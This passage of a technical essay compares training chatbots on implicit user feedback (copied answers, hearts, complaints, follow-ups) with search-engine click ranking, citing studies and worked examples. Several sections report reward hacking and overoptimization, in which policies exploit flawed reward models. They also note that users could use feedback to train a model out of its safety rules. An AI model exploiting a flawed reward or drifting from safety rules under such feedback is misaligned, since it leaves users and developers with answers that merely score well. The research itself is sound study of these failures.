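$$0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.375=0.5$$

This is the estimate we started with, so the update leaves it unchanged. But if we start with a 40% chance of satisfaction and a 50% propensity, the average target is 0.4, so that estimate doesn't change either. Both pairs of values predict the same copying rate. To tell them apart, the method has to rely on patterns across different answers and on what the two networks can represent. The starting values may also affect the result.

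### How ImplicitRM performed

Wang and colleagues had no real copying data, so they simulated it using three datasets of rated responses. They labelled a response satisfactory if its rating was above the median, then simulated whether a user would copy it. They then tested how well each method recovered the original labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

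| Dataset | Uncopied answers count as bad | Inverse propensity weighting | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Propensity weighting alone helped little, because the version tested still treated every uncopied answer as bad. The best of the other methods all allow for wrong labels or for good answers among the uncopied ones. They achieved most of the improvement, and ImplicitRM added another 0.03 to 0.05.

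Removing parts of the method lowered R² on UltraFeedback. It fell from 0.52 to 0.45 when uncopied answers could no longer count as satisfactory, and to 0.39 when the propensity network stopped learning. In a separate test, the method's advantage over the simplest one was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfactory answers were copied, and 0.10 when 90% were.

The simulation is simpler than the problem it represents. As the paper describes it, the chance that a simulated user acted on a response depended only on whether the response was satisfactory, and the researchers then randomly hid some of the copies. Every satisfactory response therefore had the same chance of showing a copy. In the problem that motivates the method, that chance differs between factual answers and casual chat. The UltraFeedback ratings also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

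In a further test, the team used reward models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot. Another language model judged 93% of its answers to harmful prompts safe, compared with 84% when training had counted every uncopied answer as bad and 91% with the best alternative. The simulated copies depended on how safe the responses were, but real users who ask for harmful instructions may well copy the unsafe ones.

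ImplicitRM also assumes that only satisfied users copy an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when someone clicks by mistake. A user might also copy a wrong answer to correct it or to show a friend how bad it is.

### Learning from what users write next

Users can point out what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They counted rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and requests for clarification as negative feedback, and praise as positive. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare.

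Praise was also a risky signal. The prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. Some users had tricked the model into answering a harmful request and then praised it to encourage more. Training a model to produce whatever users praise would reward it for answering such requests.

The researchers compared several ways to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the feedback. One approach, KTO, makes praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely, without needing pairs of answers. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate, based on either the request alone or the request and the user's complaint. The table shows results with WildChat data on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

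| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

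Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it gave much worse results than ordinary new answers did, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear. A model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful and that the language models used as judges miss its value. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. Two models then revised the answers with and without feedback on the error. The researchers repeated the test on real conversations.

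| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a judge preferred that revision only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The judge saw the request and both revisions but not the user's complaint, and the request alone may not show what the user wanted.

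The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, where people's assessments of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The study tested revisions of individual answers, so it doesn't show that training on the feedback improves a model's answers to new questions.

Many complaints from one user shouldn't change the answers a model gives to everyone else. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may still want cheese. A language model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applying to every user with the same request.

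Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate the two kinds. Their method, SLIFT, splits each follow-up into parts and checks whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy that part. If so, as with a factual correction, training changes the model's default behaviour. If the part is only one acceptable way of answering, such as using a kitchen analogy, a second module learns to suggest it where it fits. The method does not learn from unrelated requests or unclear comments. In the pasta example, the vegan request should affect only the second module. But the language model itself has to judge what the original request required, so its mistakes can still end up in the default behaviour.

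Reward models can learn from users' follow-up messages too. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of user feedback from WildChat, without any pairs of responses. The model matched or beat conventional reward models, and it improved with data from more users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines follow-ups with each user's conversation history and reports clear gains when results are measured for individual users.

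### Using the model's own hindsight

A language model can often correct an answer once it has seen the user's complaint. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability as the training signal, without a reward model or labels. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. The signal for token i is

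$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

where x is the conversation so far, o is the follow-up message, and y_{<i} is the part of the answer before that token. If the follow-up lowers a token's probability from 40% to 10%, the signal is about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, so training discourages them. If the user instead asks an unrelated arithmetic question, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from the message.

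The researchers trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less on AlpacaEval and fell from 14.0% to 13.4% on the hard prompts.

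Simply imitating the logged answers was far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models had written many of those answers, and users had shown some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, so users could gradually train the model to ignore safety rules.

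### When users thank the model for failing

Small errors in reading feedback can accumulate if a model keeps learning from its users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that shopped for simulated users in an online store. Each night the model trained on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp tested each judge in several runs, most lasting 14 days. The untrained model scored about 13 out of 100.

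When the judge had access to the true result, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average rose to 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two.

A separate model that judged users' reactions could do better, but it sometimes gave failures high scores because the user was polite. In one case, the shopping assistant bought nothing, and the simulated user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of five runs, the assistant was trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

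Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of reactions in which users complained politely or gave up as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model had only about two examples a day to learn from. By day 60, these four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause of the decline is unknown, since almost all their examples were genuine successes.

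Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know whether the task succeeded. In a customer-service test, one simulated customer asked an agent to cancel all their flights. The customer couldn't see the booking database and thanked the agent, even though it hadn't completed the task. The judge interpreted such thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on the accepted conversations, its success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. The rate still fell to 13% when the model trained only on true successes, so false thanks can't explain the whole decline.

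Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The models were also very small, and in the shop they mainly learned to complete a purchase, not to choose better products.

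Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's feedback only when the user could check the result, and also proposes learning from later actions such as returns and cancellations. If a customer thanked the agent for cancelling a flight and then found that the booking still existed, the customer's later actions would correct the earlier feedback, though perhaps only after the model had trained on it.

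## Where the comparison with search ranking fails

Companies that train chatbots on hearts, copied answers and complaints are repeating what search companies did with clicks. They often reuse the same models of behaviour. For example, ImplicitRM treats a copied answer much as the examination model treats a click. But search engines have several advantages that chatbots usually lack. A search engine ranks short lists of pages that other people wrote, can shuffle their positions, has room to show several results, and uses scores whose size hardly matters.

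### Writing the answer instead of ordering pages

A ranking function can only order pages that already exist. If it wrongly favours pages with lots of exclamation marks, the damage depends on how many such pages people have written. A language model trained on the same faulty score can learn to put exclamation marks in every answer. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that no annotator judged.

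*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The untrained chatbot gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model overrates the rare one. Suppose it scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. The formula for the KL-penalized policy then gives these results:

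| | First | Second | Third | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild training helps because the reward model correctly scores the two responses that make up nearly all of the chatbot's output. With a weaker KL penalty, the reward model's one error determines the result.

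Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2023, with a larger reward model standing in for people. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes their result, if a chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, true quality follows

$$Q = d_0 + d_1 D - d_2 D^2$$

where D is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the constants depend on the reward model's size. Quality peaks at D = d₁/(2d₂) and then falls. DPO shows a similar pattern without a separate reward model, even before it has gone through its data once.

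One reply is that web pages aren't fixed either. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) studies publishers who edit their pages in response to the rankings. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), less successful publishers copy the top-ranked ones, which makes pages more alike, and rankers built on language models favour pages that language models wrote. *RLRF* (2025) trains language models on a ranker's feedback to write pages that rank higher.

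The reply is partly right, because a chatbot should be compared with a search engine together with all the authors who write for it. But those authors compete with each other, and the search company can change its ranking without their help. In RLHF, the same developer controls both the language model and the reward model that scores its output, and each training step directly adjusts the language model towards a higher score.

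A developer who runs both the model that writes responses and the model that judges them can also use the first to find the second's mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset whose preferences came from a language model instead of people. On 37,614 new comparisons, the five models' average picked the right response 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement among the models is therefore a rough sign of error, and measuring it requires no new labels.

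Two small language models then play a game. The Leader writes an answer y to a prompt x. The Follower reads it and writes a rival answer y′ that the preference models P₁ to P₅ will disagree about, while the Leader learns to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. Apart from KL penalties, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{Leader}}\ \max_{\text{Follower}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_i\; P_i(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\Big]$$

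A pair of answers is contested if the preference models disagree about it as much as they do about the most disputed tenth of pairs from untrained policies. The preference models misjudged 34.3% of all pairs from the untrained policies and 19.4% of those from the trained ones. But the share of pairs that were both contested and misjudged rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. So the game produced fewer errors, and they were easier to find because about half of them were in contested pairs, compared with one in eight before.

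The Follower could also exploit a badly chosen objective. Formenti and colleagues found that a prediction's closeness to 50–50 is a better sign of error than disagreement is. But a Follower trained to maximize that closeness could copy the Leader's answer word for word, since no preference model can favour one of two identical answers.

They also give a reason to expect more errors from preference models like those in Nash learning. A reward model pools all the comparisons that involve a response, while the most general preference model learns each pair separately. If one score per response fits people's preferences, and annotators judge every pair among 100 responses equally often, the paper's upper limit on the worst error at 95% confidence is about six times as high for the preference model as for the reward model. But these are bounds, and real preference models also learn from similar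 pairs. Nobody has yet tested whether relabelling the contested pairs makes preference models harder to exploit.

### Reasons that nobody records

A search engine records where it showed each result, and it can swap results to measure the effect of position. But the reasons for someone's reaction to a single answer mostly go unrecorded. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to Spanish translations of product titles. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had no correlation with the users' (−0.05). One title for bean seeds got 1 star from users and 4.66 from the annotators.

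The annotators barely agreed with each other either (a kappa of 0.12), so these strings of keywords may just be hard to rate. But users could also have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole purchase, and the log doesn't show which. A single rating, such as a heart on a chatbot's answer, also involves no skipped alternative, whereas a click on the third search result is informative because the user passed over the first two.

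Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes much of this uncertainty, and developers can shuffle their order. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The answer in the first position won 49.94% of the time, so order made no measurable difference.

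Style did affect which answer won. The table shows how an answer's odds of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, with the other features and the chatbots' overall strength held equal. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words.

| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of beating an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
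| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

To correct for these effects when ranking chatbots, developers add them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here, s is each chatbot's strength, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on feature f, and γ_f is the fitted effect of that feature. If chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against B but always uses two standard deviations more bold text, the correction lowers its expected share of the votes to about 55%.

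In the French data, the full correction moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. Yet comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the corrected ranking measures ability better. A search engine can show the same page in two positions without changing it, but a longer answer contains more than a shorter one, so correcting for length may remove real quality along with padding. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

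Results differ in other arenas. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a chatbot's typical answer length correlated with its rating at 0.78, and correcting for style narrowed the spread among ten models from 365 points to 208. In *SocialArena* (2026), where raters had to justify every choice, the longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons. Those answers were short pieces of role-play, though, so the justifications may not fully explain the result. Raters there slightly favoured the second answer, choosing it 43.63% of the time and the first 39.23%.

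*compar:IA* (2026) names other influences that are hard to remove, including an answer's opening words, the chatbot's speed, and users who vote without reading both answers. To test whether a reward model relies on style, *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real votes in which people preferred one answer even though length or heavy formatting favored the other.

Presentation order matters much more when language models do the judging. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked four models to choose between pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges favoured the first answer for every criterion and language tested. Some also favoured longer answers more than human raters did, GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 points,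 though Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) points out that reward models avoid the order problem because they score each response separately. They can still learn a bias toward longer responses from the people or models whose choices they train on.

### Old logs and long answers

Propensity weighting lets a search engine learn from clicks on an old ranking. The equivalent for a language model is to weight each logged response by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one was. A response is a sequence of tokens, so the weight is a product:

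$$W = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

where ρ_t is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for token t. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A heart on that response would count as much as 17,000 hearts on responses whose probability had not changed. Weights for positions on a results page are more like 5 or 10.

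Weights can vary widely even when the ratios average 1. Suppose a response's weight is the product of 200 independent ratios, each equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550. By the usual estimate of effective sample size, 2,550 logged responses are about as useful as one fresh response.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-5's ratings as the ground truth. The task was to identify the better of two chatbot configurations. Reweighting logged answers identified it 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Limiting the extreme weights raised the figure only to 47%. Generating new answers from each configuration, and scoring them with a cheap judge calibrated on a small sample of GPT-5's ratings, raised it to 94%.

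Controlling the weights failed because the logs had too few answers like those the new configurations would write. For configurations that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19–49% of logged answers were of the kind the new one typically writes, and no weighting can recover users' reactions to answers they never saw. The probabilities were also unreliable. For an exact copy of the old configuration, every weight should have been 1, but the computed weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual size.

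Search and advertising have these problems too. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) clipped the weights because their variance has no upper limit, and *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (2020) describes high variance when a system recommends items that the old one rarely chose. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, note that large advertising systems often lack the old system's probabilities. Translation services always show their most likely translation, so their logs contain no random variation to learn from. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) studies this case.

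Weights do work for very recent data. During reinforcement learning, a model writes a large batch of responses and is updated several times on them, so the later updates use text from a slightly older version of the model. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) corrects for this by weighting whole responses instead of single tokens. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which reduces a weight of 17,000 to 1.05. But a 20-token response with the same token ratios also gets 1.05, although its true weight is only 2.7.

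Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, keep the full product but shrink large values smoothly. For responses that scored above average, they replace W with

$$\phi(W) = W^2\, e^{3(1-W)}$$

which is 1 when W is 1, about 0.2 when W is 2, and nearly 0 when W is 5. Training therefore mostly ignores responses that the model has become much more likely to write since it produced them. With eight updates per batch, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. An 8-billion-parameter model only tied with the best alternative, at 60.9%. These tasks have answers that a program can check, and the stale text came from a recent version of the same model, so the result doesn't extend to months of chat logs from a different one.

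For older logs, the most promising repair is to learn a smaller decision. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, sort logged texts into a few strategies, such as different styles of film description. Their method has three steps:

1. Learn groups that predict users' reactions and that the old system used in many different contexts.
2. Learn which group works best in each context, ignoring groups that the old system rarely used there.
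3. Let the old system write until it produces a text from the chosen group.

If the old system picks the chosen style 10% of the time, step 3 takes ten attempts on average. On a benchmark of personalized film descriptions, the method raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. The rewards came from a simulator trained on real responses. The method can't find the best text within a group or produce a style that the old system never used.

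*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and learns which prompt to give it for each user. Feedback on one sentence also counts, though less, towards similar sentences, which keeps the weights small. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) limits the decision to which tool and style a health coach should use. It also corrects for how likely each user is to leave a rating, much as ImplicitRM does for copying.

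The eBay team avoided the problem in another way. When a Spanish speaker searched and then clicked on a translated title, the team scored the title by the fraction of the query's words it contained. If the query was the Spanish for "bicycle lock", a title with the user's word for "bicycle" but a different word for "lock" scored 0.5. Developers can compute this score for any new translation, so they don't have to reweight the old ones. Training on this score improved the translations, while training on the star ratings brought no significant improvement.

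### One answer for everyone who asks

In the "jaguar" example, 60% of searchers want the car and 40% want the animal. If everyone looks at the first result and 80% look at the second, a page with a car result above an animal result serves 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 92% of them. Two car results serve only 60%. The search engine has to aim for variety to get this benefit.

A chatbot that answers only about the car also serves 60% of users. It could cover both meanings, which works for facts but makes the answer longer. Combining answers works less well for matters of taste. A medium-length answer may please neither people who want a short one nor people who want a long one, as with the medium summary, which had the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility.

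Asking the user which they meant serves everyone but takes an extra turn. If a right answer is worth 1 and having to answer a question subtracts c, asking scores 1 − c and guessing scores 0.6, so asking is better if c is below 0.4. With a 95–5 split, c would have to be below 0.05. Cursor's coding model asked too many questions when the reward didn't penalize them, which shows why the penalty belongs in the reward.

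Developers can also have the chatbot show more than one answer. *Copilot Arena* (2025), an extension for a code editor, shows two completions at once from different models, in random order. The programmer accepts the top or bottom one with a keystroke, or keeps typing. Unlike a single answer, the pair serves two tastes and records what the programmer passed over. Showing two answers works better for a few lines of code than for long essays, and programmers accept fewer completions when they wait longer.

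### When the size of a score matters

A search ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Page A appears above page B whether its score is 1 point higher or 4. A KL-penalized policy also depends on the size of the gap. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, response A is 2.7 times as likely as response B if its score is 1 point higher, and 55 times as likely if its score is 4 points higher.

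A training loss that is harmless in search can therefore cause trouble in a chatbot. The ranking support vector machine gives A a score 1 higher than B's whether 51% or 99% of comparisons favour A. A results page correctly ranks A above B in both cases. But a policy built from those scores with β = 1 would choose A 73% of the time in both cases, which is too often when 51% favour A and too rarely when 99% do.

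Search ranking also limits the effect of a scoring error, because an overrated page can rise no higher than first place. But if a reward model overrates a response by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the odds of the policy giving that response rather than any other are multiplied by e³, or about 20.

Some ranking systems also need scores of accurate size, such as an online shop that adds up predicted clicks and purchases. And a chatbot can use the order of the scores alone if it writes n answers and shows the one with the highest score. No answer can then become more than n times as likely as before. In the three-response example, picking the best of 16 gives the overrated response 28% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy with β = 0.02. Average acceptability is 0.76, still slightly higher than before training. This method requires writing 16 answers to every question.

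### What carries over

Randomizing presentation order carries over from search ranking almost unchanged. It takes little effort with human raters, and developers can run a language-model judge on both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree.

Fresh data from the current model matters even more than in search, because training changes what the model writes. This is why Cursor uses a five-hour cycle. In work described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slowed the decline in true quality, but each round helped less than the one before. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tries to adapt faster by giving the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which differ between ordinary responses and those that exploit the reward.

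The training losses from search ranking carry over most directly. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as a query and the possible responses as pages. Each response's score is the reward that DPO computes from the response's probabilities under the original model and the model being trained. For lists of two responses, DPO's loss is then an existing ranking loss, and the loss in SLiC, another chatbot-training method, is the one from Joachims's ranking support vector machine.

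Longer lists open up other ranking losses. The team's preferred one, LiPO-λ, uses the DPO loss on every pair in the list but multiplies it by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where ψ is a response's quality label between 0 and 1 and τ its current rank under the model. The first factor gives more weight to pairs with very different labels, and the second to pairs near the top of the list.

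A loss that uses only the order of the labels treats a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the responses have the same ranks in both lists, LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list.

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on lists of eight responses that a larger model had labelled. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's text to a reference text.

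| Loss | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Softmax, often used for clicks | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Pairs, as in the ranking support vector machine | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Pairs, as in DPO | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Whole order at once | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Training on relative judgements worked far better than fitting each label separately, as it does with click data. The softmax loss did poorly because it suits lists where users clicked on one or two results and ignored the rest, whereas all eight responses here were plausible. LiPO-λ clearly beat DPO on dialogue, but its lead on summaries was within the margin of error.

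Human raters saw a larger difference in the summaries. When choosing among three summaries, they preferred LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the whole-order method's 16%; the rest were ties. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

LiPO-λ does not determine whose preference prevails when people disagree. Each label is the response's average chance of beating the others in its list, so the method favours responses with a high Borda count. The lists come from the model before training, and Liu and colleagues leave generating new lists during training to later work. Labelling each new list would take many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the list's length, from 28 for eight responses to 120 for sixteen.
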